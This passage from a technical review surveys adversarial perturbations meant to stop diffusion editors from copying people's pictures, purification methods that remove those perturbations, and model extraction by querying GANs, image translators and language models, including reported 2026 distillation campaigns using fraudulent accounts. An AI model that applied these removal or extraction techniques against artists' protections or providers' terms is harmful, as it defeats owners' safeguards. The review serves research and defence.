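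Xue and colleagues also tried minimising the semantic loss instead of maximising it. This blurred the edits, although one might expect a lower loss to help the denoiser. They tentatively suggest that lowering the loss pulls the picture towards an average of the training images. The blurring is consistent with the view that the attack works through the code, since a step in either direction moves the code away from where it should be.

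### Diffusion without an encoder

A pixel-space diffusion model adds and removes noise directly on pixels. If the encoder is the weak part, such a model should be hard to attack. Xue and Chen (2024) tested this in *Pixel is a Barrier*. They perturbed images to maximise the denoising error of several models, then edited those images with SDEdit, which adds a moderate amount of noise to a picture and removes it again.

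They measured the damage by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image classifier first converts each picture into a list of features. One then computes the mean $\mu$ of the features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (how much they vary, separately and together) for two sets of pictures, and compares the sets by

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

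With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For example, means of 0 and 3 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 give 9 + 1 = 10. Identical sets score 0. Xue and Chen compared the edited pictures with a reference set of ordinary ones, so a higher FID means the edits look less natural.

| Model | Where it removes noise | No perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
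|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent space | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT, with a transformer as denoiser | Latent space | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, second stage | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

The reference pictures differ between models, so only the changes along a row are comparable. At 16/255, FID rises by 181 points for Stable Diffusion and by one point for Guided Diffusion. DiT also breaks, and it is a useful control because its denoiser has a different architecture from Stable Diffusion's. The more compute-intensive diffusion attack of Salman and colleagues also failed on pixel-space models.

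FID does not fully capture how well a perturbation protects a picture. In the earlier study by Xue and colleagues, edits had FIDs of 206 to 232 under the blurring attack and 342 to 375 under PhotoGuard, yet the 53 people they surveyed ranked the blurring attack as the stronger protection. The difference between a rise of 181 points and a rise of one is too large for this limitation to matter much.

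Xue and Chen suggest that a pixel-space denoiser is robust because training exposes it to random noise of every strength. If pixels range from −1 to 1, an attack with a budget of 16/255 can change each one by up to 0.125. At a noise level where the picture is scaled by 0.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, that perturbation shrinks to 0.1, much smaller than the noise. If an encoder had first amplified it tenfold, it would be 1.0, larger than the noise. But an attacker coordinates the changes across thousands of pixels, and a network could in principle detect the pattern even when the noise is larger at each pixel. Training on random noise therefore makes robustness plausible but does not guarantee it.

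The question matters in practice because pixel-space models may become more common. They need a lot of computation at high resolution, but *DiP*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, reduces it by generating the overall structure and the local detail in separate stages. Pixel-space models have no encoder, so owners could not protect pictures from them by attacking one. Xue and Chen even use these models to remove protective perturbations from images.

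### How robust is the denoiser?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Xue and colleagues. They attacked one component of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a time, changing the pixels to push its output as far as possible from normal. Attacking a set of convolutional layers inside the U-Net, Stable Diffusion's denoiser, did the most damage, raising FID from 168 to 206. Attacking the encoder raised it only to 173.

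Random noise of the same size gave an FID of 179, so by this measure Zhang and colleagues' encoder attack was no better than noise. Salman and colleagues measured FID from the edits of the clean images, and in their experiments the encoder attack clearly beat noise, with an FID of 131 against 83. Zhang and colleagues ran only 15 steps and used no target image, so their encoder attack may have been weak. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, attacks on the two targets did equal damage.

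Their perturbations are also in the pixels, so they pass through the encoder before reaching the U-Net. The experiment shows which quantity is most worth disrupting, but the encoder could still be amplifying the perturbations. The same applies to PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, which reached an FID of 168, compared with 131 for the encoder attack.

A successful attack on pixel-space models is harder to reconcile with a robust denoiser. In *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) disrupt the features inside the denoiser's U-Net rather than targeting its prediction error. This damaged SDEdit edits by pixel-space models and did about as well as existing attacks on latent ones. By contrast, *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, a later version of Xue and Chen's study, found that even attacks adapted to pixel-space models failed. The results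 do not directly contradict each other, because Shih and colleagues limit how much the image's features may change but set no fixed limit per pixel.

The evidence so far supports only the claim that denoisers resist attacks on their prediction error when the attacker can change each pixel only slightly. Xue and colleagues themselves found that the gradients through the denoiser were weak and unstable, and in autoencoders weak gradients can hide a vulnerability. When an attack targets features halfway through the U-Net, the gradients have a shorter path back to the pixels, which may be part of why it works.

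### Attention in transformer editors

Newer editors use the owner's picture differently. FLUX.1 Kontext, an open-weight editor, has a transformer as its denoiser and works on three groups of tokens: the text of the instruction, patches of the image it is generating (the target), and patches of the owner's picture (the reference). Information passes between the groups through attention. For each target token $q$, the network computes a score $s_{qk}$ against every token $k$ and converts the scores into weights

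$$A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{qj}}}, \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{k\in text} A_{qk}}_{a} + \underbrace{\sum_{k\in target} A_{qk}}_{b} + \underbrace{\sum_{k\in reference} A_{qk}}_{r} = 1$$

The weights determine how much each token contributes to the next version of $q$. Because each row of weights sums to one, an attacker who lowers the reference's share $r$ raises the other two shares.

In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) first tried the counterpart of the semantic loss, increasing FLUX Kontext's denoising error. This slightly blurred the edits and changed their lighting, but the faces remained recognisable. When the researchers instead removed the attention from target to reference by hand, the output lost all connection with the photograph. Their method, DeContext, computes a perturbation with a similar effect by maximising $1 - r$, averaged over target tokens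 and layers. Each step samples one of 60 editing instructions and a noise level near the start of denoising, where the reference has most influence.

On portraits of celebrities, the similarity between the output face and the original fell from 0.79 to 0.12, while raising the denoising error left it at 0.68. The effect depended heavily on the choice of layers. FLUX Kontext begins with 19 double blocks, which have separate weights for text and image tokens, and continues with 38 single blocks, which process all tokens alike. Face similarity was 0.52 when attention was suppressed in the double blocks and 0.13 when it was suppressed in the first 25 single blocks.

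Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) object in *Copying as Defense* that an editor can still follow the instruction when it can't attend to the reference image. Suppose a target token gives 0.2 of its attention to the instruction text, 0.5 to the target and 0.3 to the reference. Removing the reference's share and rescaling the rest raises the text's share to 0.29 and the target's to 0.71. Putting all the attention on the reference leaves none for the text. They forced both changes by hand in the early double blocks of FLUX Kontext. Without attention to the reference, the model still produced plausible images that matched the instruction. With all attention on the reference, it reproduced that image, and a black square produced a black output.

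Copying-as-Defense (CaD) therefore searches for a perturbation that maximises

$$-\,\mathrm{mean}_q\,(1 - r_q)^2$$

in the first ten double blocks of FLUX Kontext. The square gives extra weight to target tokens that still draw mostly on other sources. The computation can stop after the tenth block, so a step takes about half as long as a DeContext step.

The main test used 30 synthetic full-body images and 20 portraits, with 15 edits of each and a budget of 12/255. A vision-language model counted an edit as successful if it carried out the instruction, preserved the person's identity and had no major defects. In the table, Diff-PGD is the attack that raises the denoising error.

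| Editor and images | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | Diff-PGD | DeContext | CaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Kontext, portraits | 82.0% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| FLUX Kontext, full body | 81.6% | 81.8% | 44.2% | 24.9% | 5.1% |
| FIBO Edit, portraits | 80.0% | 82.3% | 52.7% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| FIBO Edit, full body | 81.8% | 81.3% | 47.6% | 66.4% | 56.4% |

PhotoGuard, which attacks only the encoder, makes almost no difference here. Moving the code towards grey damages edits by Stable Diffusion but is not enough against these editors. FLUX's autoencoder may be harder to distort because it keeps 16 numbers for each cell of the latent grid, where Stable Diffusion 1.5 keeps four, but nobody has tested this explanation here. Xue and colleagues had switched PhotoGuard to Mist's pattern because it worked better, so grey may also be a poor target. The encoder still matters in the attention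 attacks, because their perturbations must pass through it to reach the transformer.

DeContext and CaD make edits fail in different ways. On full-body images, a measure of how well the output matches the requested description was 22.4 without protection, 22.3 under DeContext and 18.7 under CaD. DeContext's outputs often show the requested scene with a different person, which the judge counts as a failed edit. Face similarity fell from 0.78 without protection to 0.28 under DeContext and 0.27 under CaD, so an owner who fears only impersonation may gain little from CaD over DeContext. CaD's copies must be badly degraded, because a faithful copy would have kept the face.

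To isolate the effect of direction, Abdel Magid and colleagues also minimised attention to the reference in the same double blocks. Edits succeeded 80.7% of the time with attention minimised, compared with 5.1% with it maximised. This comparison understates how well suppression can work, because Shen and colleagues had already found that it works poorly in the double blocks. Suppression is much more effective in the single blocks, where DeContext applies it.

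Abdel Magid and colleagues also argue that suppression works better on portraits than on full-body pictures. FLUX Kontext divides a 512 by 512 pixel image into 1,024 tokens. The person fills 92% of these tokens in one of their portraits, but only 31% in a full-body picture, where the face fills 5%. An attack on the full-body picture can therefore lower the average attention mostly by reducing attention to the background. DeContext's success rate was only slightly lower on full-body images than on portraits, which gives this argument limited support.

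On FIBO Edit, CaD was by far the best method for portraits, but on full-body images it left 56.4% of edits successful, while Diff-PGD left only 47.6%. Some of the failed edits also had visible defects instead of resembling clean copies of the input. A method that exploits early attention in one transformer therefore doesn't necessarily work as well in another. For full-body images on FIBO Edit, the denoising error was the better target, although it had seemed a poor one.

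Both Shen and colleagues and Abdel Magid and colleagues assume white-box access to the editor while they compute the perturbation. An owner can have this access to an open-weight editor, but against a closed service the perturbation would have to transfer from another model. Xue and colleagues found that perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked on versions 1.5 and 2.1. Zhang and colleagues saw little transfer between Stable Diffusion and InstructPix2Pix, an editor with a different structure. Shen and colleagues leave protection against black-box editors to future work.

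## Do protective perturbations survive once an image is published?

An owner has to choose a protective perturbation before publishing a picture, without knowing what anyone will do with it. Whoever downloads the picture can compress it, resize it or clean it up, and can then pick an editing model that the owner never considered. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, write the resulting edit as

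$$x_{edit} = E(P(x+\delta),\, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $P$ is any processing before the edit, $E$ is the editor and $y$ is the instruction. The owner controls only $\delta$. To last, it must spoil the edit for every $P$ and $E$ that someone might choose later, while a copyist needs only one combination that works.

Processing an image to remove a perturbation is called purification. Researchers first used it to defend classifiers, with limited success, because an attacker who knew the method could compute a new perturbation to get past it. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) point out in *BlurGuard* that an image's owner cannot do the same once the image is published.

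### A test with human judges

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, tested how well protection prevents style imitation. They protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, a tool that raises the denoising error. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures, either directly or with one of four countermeasures based largely on existing image tools, and generated pictures for ten prompts. Five online workers compared each result with an imitation from a model trained on the unprotected originals, judging quality and style separately.

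The success rate is the share of judgements that favour the imitation made from protected art. At 50% the protection makes no visible difference, and at 0% it always makes the imitation worse. The most effective countermeasure reached a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. It worked about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), although the model had probably seen little of the contemporary artists' work in training.

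Glaze was fairly weak even without a countermeasure. The workers preferred imitations from Glaze-protected art 30% of the time, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attributed the gap to their use of a standard public fine-tuning script, which differed slightly from the one Glaze's developers had used.

They also report a best-of-four result, in which a forger tries every countermeasure and keeps the best picture for each prompt. This beat imitation from unprotected art, but the figure is inflated because the same workers' votes were used both to pick the best picture and to score it. If every countermeasure had a true success rate of 43% and the five workers voted independently, taking the highest of four scores would give about 65% on average without any real improvement.

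Most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part, so the judges were laypeople, who may miss differences that an artist would see. Hönig and colleagues answer that laypeople are also potential buyers. Results also varied between artists, and the countermeasures did worst for artists whom the model imitated badly even from unprotected work.

### Removing a perturbation

Xue and Chen built a purification method, PDM-Pure, on pixel-space diffusion models because these models resist most of these perturbations. Edits of unprotected pictures had an FID of 166. AdvDM raised it to 297 with a budget of 16/255, and PDM-Pure brought it back down to 161. An earlier method with a weaker pixel-space model lowered the FID from 375 to 220 for PhotoGuard and from 372 to 230 for Mist. Cleaning the same pictures with a latent diffusion model did not lower the FID (385 and 380), because perturbations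 transfer well from one latent model to another.

A latent model can still remove a protective perturbation if it differs enough from the model the owner designed the perturbation against. Zhao and colleagues computed six kinds of protection on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and removed them with EditorClean, a purification method based on a FLUX model. When a perturbation fails to transfer to another classifier, only the attack on that classifier fails, but when it fails to transfer to another image generator, that generator can also produce a clean copy of the picture, which anyone can then edit with any model, including Stable Diffusion 1.5.

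Across 2,100 edits, the FID between edits of protected and clean pictures fell from 70 to 34 for PhotoGuard, from 60 to 25 for AdvDM and from 72 to 30 for Mist. Some damage remained, since compressing a clean picture gives an FID of only 14. Switching from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.0 without purification hardly weakened the protections, so the mismatch between versions of the same model is too small to defeat them.

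*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) uses artists' publicly available protection tools to generate examples, learns from them what the perturbations look like, then detects and removes them. One target is NightShade, which aims to corrupt a model's training by linking an artist's style to unrelated concepts. In tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of NightShade images and flagged no unprotected ones. In June 2025 the University of Cambridge put the combined downloads of Glaze and NightShade at almost nine million. Detection need not harm artists if a developer drops every flagged picture from the training set, as the artists wanted, but it does harm them if the developer removes the perturbations and trains on the pictures anyway.

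### Why perturbations fade

*VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to perturbations from 24 protection methods inside Stable Diffusion 1.5. The latent codes of protected pictures still resembled those of the originals, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.65. The paper also reports that, for this model's encoder, the mean of the latent code changes by at most 0.67 times as much as the pixels. That seems to contradict the earlier finding that codes change up to ten times as much as pixels, but the two results may be based on different definitions of size.

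Suppose a perturbation changes each of the 786,432 numbers in a 512 by 512 colour image by 0.1, and this changes each of the 16,384 numbers in the code by 0.5, five times as much. The Euclidean length of the whole change still falls from 89 to 64, a ratio of 0.72, because the code has one forty-eighth as many numbers.

Editing then adds noise to the code. At step 700 of the noise schedule, a standard setting for strong edits, the code and any perturbation in it shrink to about 0.2 of their original size, well below the noise. Both shrink by the same factor, so the perturbation stays as strong relative to the picture as it was before. But the denoiser was trained to rebuild plausible pictures from noisy codes, and faint traces of a face probably match what it learned better than faint traces of a perturbation do.

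Qiu and colleagues measured how protective perturbations affect edits at different noise levels. ACE, a protection designed against fine-tuning, produced an FID of 168 at step 100, 57 at step 500 and 10 at step 900. Smooth, a protection computed for heavier noise, produced 124 at step 700 but 7 at step 900. Part of this final drop occurs because so much noise also leaves very little of the original picture to copy.

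Compression and resizing weaken a perturbation before it reaches the encoder. Kim and colleagues found that existing perturbations contain more fine detail than natural pictures, and compression removes fine detail first. In *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate the loss from resizing. People often share photos of 10 megapixels or more, which editors shrink to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels. If a perturbation has equal energy at every level of detail, shrinking each side of the image by a factor of $s$ leaves $1/s^2$ of that energy, or one sixteenth when $s = 4$.

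### Attempts to make them last

Kim et al., Qiu et al. and Guo et al. designed perturbations to withstand these losses. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did the same in *DiE-VL*, and several of them also worked on EditorClean.

| Method | Editors tested | Transformations tested |
|---|---|---|
| BlurGuard | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and 3.5, FLUX.1-dev, InstructPix2Pix | Seven purification methods, from JPEG compression to PDM-Pure |
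| VOID | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, two related models, FLUX.1 Kontext, FLUX.2 klein | Noise, blurring, JPEG compression, purification, retraining the editor |
| SRIM (Guo and colleagues) | Two sizes of FLUX.2 klein, FLUX.2 dev, InstructPix2Pix | Shrinking by factors of 2 to 8, noise, blurring, JPEG compression, a pass through the autoencoder |
| DiE-VL | Step1X-Edit, Qwen-Image-Edit | JPEG compression, resizing to 0.7 and 1.2 times the original size |

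BlurGuard blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each region of the picture, so that the perturbation's fine detail looks more natural. Kim and colleagues scored each picture after whichever purification method weakened its protection most. BlurGuard kept 92.9% of its effect on FID, while the other methods kept 38% to 48%. However, its effect was much weaker before purification, with an FID of 116 compared with 189 to 256 for the others. After purification, its FID was 108, about 10% higher than the best of the others, which ranged from 91 to 98. Adding BlurGuard to Mist made a larger difference, raising Mist's FID after purification from 91 to 138.

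VOID targets the encoder's variance, which is about eight times as sensitive to pixel changes as the mean. The perturbation raises the variance until the code is too noisy to represent the image, and a second loss term weakens the prompt's influence. Many edits came out as pure noise, and VOID's FID averaged 365 across six ways of copying or editing images, compared with 113 for the best of the 24 earlier methods.

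The effect was smaller on FLUX.1 Kontext (105) and FLUX.2 klein (87), where edits were distorted but still recognisable as pictures. In one Stable Diffusion editing test, blurring lowered VOID's FID from 299 to 162, and the strongest countermeasure lowered it to 113. The main tests did not include PDM-Pure or EditorClean, so they do not show how VOID would perform against either.

SRIM deals with the unknown resize. Let $D_s(\delta)$ be the relative change in the code after the editor shrinks the picture by a factor of $s$. SRIM looks for the perturbation that does best at its weakest scale:

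$$\max_{\delta}\;\min_{s}\; D_s(\delta)$$

Trying every scale at every step would take too long, so each step uses one scale and favours those where the protection has been weakest so far. Guo and colleagues tested 160 photos with a median of 11.3 megapixels. They compared edits of protected and clean photos using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look (0 for identical pictures). At the weakest scale, SRIM reached 0.46 on the smaller FLUX.2 klein, while Mist reached 0.19, even after Guo and colleagues adapted it to work across scales.

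Most of this gain came from the loss rather than the focus on the weakest scale, since the same loss averaged over scales already reached 0.38. The loss pushes the code away from the original without any target image, and on average it did about twice as much damage as PhotoGuard's grey target. This supports the suspicion that grey is a poor target for newer editors. JPEG compression remains a serious problem for SRIM, cutting its score at the weakest scale from 0.40 to 0.15 on a subset of 40 photos.

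DiE-VL targets editors in which a vision-language model processes the picture and the instruction together, and its perturbation changes how that model represents both. A separate model scored how well each edit followed its instruction on a scale from 0 to 10. Protection lowered the average score from 8.85 to 1.10 on Step1X-Edit and from 9.29 to 2.39 on Qwen-Image-Edit, while the best earlier method lowered it only to 5.70 and 8.42, respectively.

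On a subset of 50 edits, the stronger of two JPEG compression settings raised the score under DiE-VL from 2.00 to 6.52 on Qwen-Image-Edit, but only from 1.30 to 2.10 on Step1X-Edit. Both editors contain Qwen2.5-VL, the vision-language model that Zhao and colleagues used to compute the perturbations, so transfer to an editor with a different vision-language model is untested. The main experiments did not include purification.

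### Raising the cost of copying

Some toolmakers argue that a protection need not be perfect if it makes copying hard enough to deter people. Salman and colleagues put this aim in the title of their PhotoGuard paper. Qiu and colleagues likewise want VOID to "raise the cost of unauthorized mimicry", and they accept that future attacks may weaken it. Glaze's developers responded to Hönig and colleagues with version 2.1, which resists the countermeasures in their study. The update can't protect images already online, and replacing those images may not help because older copies can remain in archives.

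Whether the argument holds depends partly on how much computation removal takes. EditorClean takes about a minute per picture on a consumer graphics card, so cleaning 18 pictures by one artist would take less than 20 minutes. Protecting a single photo takes about three minutes with SRIM and ten with DiE-VL, on more powerful hardware. Zhao and colleagues did not test EditorClean on either, so removing those perturbations may take more computation. At a minute each, cleaning ten million protected pictures for large-scale training would take 19 years on one graphics processor, or a week on a thousand. A large developer could afford that, or could leave the pictures out.

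Hönig and colleagues warn that protection can also backfire, because artists who trust a tool too much may publish work they would otherwise have held back. Weighing that risk against any deterrence requires knowing how copyists behave, which image quality scores do not measure. The closest figure is the 30% success rate for imitation against Glaze without countermeasures. The rate for unprotected pictures would be about 50%, so Glaze did make these imitations somewhat worse.

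A more direct experiment would give volunteers either protected or unprotected pictures and ask them to imitate the artists, using ordinary tools and a fixed amount of time. It would record how many succeed, how many look for a countermeasure, and how many give up or switch to another artist. For large-scale training, the relevant evidence would be developers' records of whether they discard protected pictures, clean them or ignore the protection.

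## How much of a generative model can be copied by querying it?

An attacker can train a surrogate model on the target model's outputs. The surrogate copies the target's behaviour rather than its parameters. The quality of the copy depends on how much each output reveals and on what else the attacker has, such as real training data or a strong model to start from.

### Copying a GAN

Hu and Pang (2021), in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, distinguish two goals. Let $p_r$ be the distribution of the target's training pictures, $p_g$ that of the pictures it generates, and $\tilde{p}_g$ that of the surrogate's pictures. They measure success by the Fréchet inception distance:

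$$\text{accuracy} = \mathrm{FID}(\tilde{p}_g, p_g), \qquad \text{fidelity} = \mathrm{FID}(\tilde{p}_g, p_r)$$

Lower values of accuracy and fidelity are better, despite the names. An attacker who wants accuracy tries to reproduce the target's outputs, including its mistakes. An attacker who wants fidelity is after the model's training data, which may be valuable or private. For classifiers, the terms mean almost the reverse, because fidelity includes copying the target's mistakes.

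The attacker collects about 50,000 generated pictures, either by querying the target with random latent codes or by downloading a batch the owner has released, and trains a new GAN on them as if they were photographs. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture, or even the distribution of its latent codes. Hu and Pang drew codes from a normal distribution and from a uniform one, and the surrogates were almost equally good.

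They attacked two designs, PGGAN and the weaker SNGAN. Both targets had learned from about 200,000 celebrity faces, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Target | Target's own FID from the training faces | Surrogate | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN | 3.40 | PGGAN | 1.02 | 4.93 |
| PGGAN | 3.40 | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| SNGAN | 7.60 | PGGAN | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| SNGAN | 7.60 | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 |

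Choosing a strong design for the surrogate mattered more than matching the target's design, as PGGAN copied SNGAN far better than a second SNGAN did. Every surrogate's output was further from the training faces than its target's output was. To find out why, Hu and Pang sorted the training faces into 30 groups of similar pictures. The target generated the most common groups too often and the rarest too seldom, and the surrogates exaggerated both tendencies.

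More queries do little about this, because they only help the attacker learn the target's own distribution more precisely. When one PGGAN copied another, going from 50,000 to 90,000 queries improved fidelity from 4.93 to 4.44. Adding about 40,000 real training faces to the original 50,000 generated ones improved it to 4.15, and 60,000 real faces brought it to 3.78, close to the target's own 3.40. However, an attacker with 60,000 real faces could train a decent GAN on those alone, so part of this gain may not come from the target.

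A surrogate can also be the starting point for a model that generates a different kind of image. Hu and Pang trained a PGGAN surrogate on 50,000 outputs from StyleGAN, a stronger model trained on more than three million bedroom photographs. They then continued training the surrogate on 168,000 classroom photographs. The resulting model had an FID of 16.47, compared with 20.34 for a PGGAN trained on the classroom photographs from random weights. The bedroom photographs are public, so training on them first might have helped as much as copying StyleGAN did.

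### Copying an image translation model

An image translation model turns one picture into another, such as a photograph into a painting in the style of Monet. This model is difficult for its owner to train because no photograph comes with Monet's painting of the same view. The owner therefore uses a set of photographs and an unrelated set of paintings, with a design such as CycleGAN, which learns to translate in both directions and to recover the original picture by translating the result back.

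The attacker's problem is easier because, as Szyller, Duddu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal*, every query produces a matching pair of a photograph and its painted version. With enough pairs, the attacker can use ordinary supervised training without needing any Monet paintings.

Szyller and colleagues queried their Monet model with 14,034 landscape photographs and trained the surrogate on the outputs. On new landscapes, the FID from real Monet paintings was 49.6 for the target and 54.0 for the surrogate. A model that turns selfies into anime faces was harder to copy, even with 162,770 photographs of celebrities. On one set of test portraits, the FID from real anime faces was 56.1 for the target and 69.4 for the surrogate. On selfies from the target's own test set, it was 69.0 for the target and 108.7 for the surrogate. The researchers had rebuilt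 this target from the design and data its developers disclosed, because the terms of use of the web service that offers the translation kept them from attacking it directly.

Szyller and colleagues also asked 125 people to rate translated pictures from 1 to 5. For anime faces, the target averaged 3.11 and the surrogate 3.08. For Monet, the averages were 3.20 and 2.91, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They still call both pairs of models equivalent, because they had decided to disregard differences of less than 0.3 standard deviations. That is about half a point, which is a generous margin when both models average near the middle of the scale.

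### Diffusion models and their adapters

There is much less evidence for diffusion models. People often adapt an image generator, for example to add an artist's style, with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Such an adapter looks like an attractive target because it is small and the base model is often public.

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) copied LoRA adapters for image classifiers rather than generative models. The attacker knows only the names of the classes. A language model writes varied prompts for each name, Stable Diffusion turns the prompts into pictures, and the target classifies them. The attacker then trains a new adapter on a public base model, using 10,000 queries. With the better of two query strategies, the surrogate reached 83% to 97% of the target's accuracy on five datasets when the surrogate and target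 used the same base model. With different base models, it reached 49% to 76%. The abstract suggests that the top figure of 96.6% also applies to different base models, but the paper's results do not support this.

*DiMEx* (2026) and *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) likewise use diffusion models to generate queries for copying another model. None of these attacks copies a diffusion model. Hu and Pang's method should in principle work on one, since it needs only the target's pictures, and an attacker querying a text-to-image service also has the prompt for each picture. But a GAN that draws faces has a much narrower range than a model that accepts any prompt, so 50,000 pictures would probably capture much less of what the second model can do. An adapter that adds a single style to a public model should be easier to copy if the attacker starts from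 the same public model.

### What a language model's answers transfer

Language models are the main commercial target, and the usual method is distillation. The target is the teacher and the surrogate the student. If the attacker sees only text, the student learns to give high probability to each token $y_t$ of the teacher's answer to a prompt $x$. If the attacker also sees the teacher's probability for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the student can match the whole distribution:

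$$L_{text} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad L_{prob} = -\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the teacher has written "She poured the" and gives "tea" a probability of 30%. A text answer shows only the word the teacher picked. To estimate the 30% with a standard error of three percentage points, the attacker would need to sample the next word about 230 times, whereas a single query that returns probabilities gives the exact figure. The probabilities also show which alternatives the teacher treats as similar. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers used to return probabilities but have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

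Text alone is still enough for useful distillation, and attackers differ mainly in how they obtain questions. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares methods that draw on a fixed pool of questions with QEDKS, which starts from only three. With a budget of 1,000 queries, QEDKS creates 498 more questions from templates and 499 as follow-ups to earlier answers.

A reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its final answer, is more useful to the student than the answer alone because it also shows how to break a problem into steps. The teacher can also score the student's own attempts, which passes on its judgement without supplying any text to imitate. Safety training transfers less reliably. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) note in *Antidistillation Sampling* that distilled models often fail to inherit the teacher's resistance to jailbreaks,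 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning by training students from several model families on the same mathematics questions. Most distilled students learned from the written solutions of a 14-billion-parameter teacher. Others learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question many times and is trained to make its correct attempts more likely. In almost every case, the distilled student was less accurate than the same model after reinforcement learning without a teacher. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results, but Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to test this combination only on models of up to three billion parameters.

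Their explanation uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ per attempt, its pass@k on that question is $1-(1-p)^k$. Take two models and two questions. The first model solves one question 90% of the time and the other never, so its accuracy is 45% and its pass@100 is 50%. The second solves each question 40% of the time, so its accuracy is 40%, but its pass@100 is almost 100%. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only correct answers that a model already finds sometimes, so the second model has more to gain from it. Distillation tends to produce models like the second one.

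A student's accuracy straight after distillation can therefore understate the teacher's contribution. Comparing the finished student with its starting point would overstate it, because some of the improvement would have come from reinforcement learning alone. A fair comparison uses two students that both finish with reinforcement learning, only one of which has learned from the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues made this comparison for small models on mathematics and found a gain from the teacher. Nobody outside the companies involved can run it for the models in the 2026 disputes.

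### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting answers from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The prompts concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. Some of those that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, and others asked it to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

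OpenAI made similar allegations that month, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Google cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, another law and policy site.

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a June 10 letter to two US senators. According to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext, the company said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered its investigations from December 2025 to August 2026. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, the report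 blamed seven China-based laboratories, including Xiaomi, and called the Alibaba-linked campaign the largest.

Anthropic observed prompts, accounts, shared payment methods and the timing of requests on its own service. It used network addresses and request metadata to attribute the traffic to particular laboratories. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic describes this evidence but does not reproduce it. The counts also need careful interpretation, because one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

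The traffic was probably meant to help train other models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. It is less clear how much the queries improved any model. Savani and colleagues distilled a student model in their mathematics experiments, using 5,231 prompts according to Libon and colleagues. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are nearly 30 times as many, so they could plausibly teach a small model a narrow skill. But the number of exchanges does not measure their effect on a large model that also learned from trillions of words of other text. Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, and it gives no measurement to support the claim. It also competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export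 controls on chips.

The US government has also inferred benefit from traffic. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns." The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios said the copies fall short of the originals' full capabilities but sell for less.

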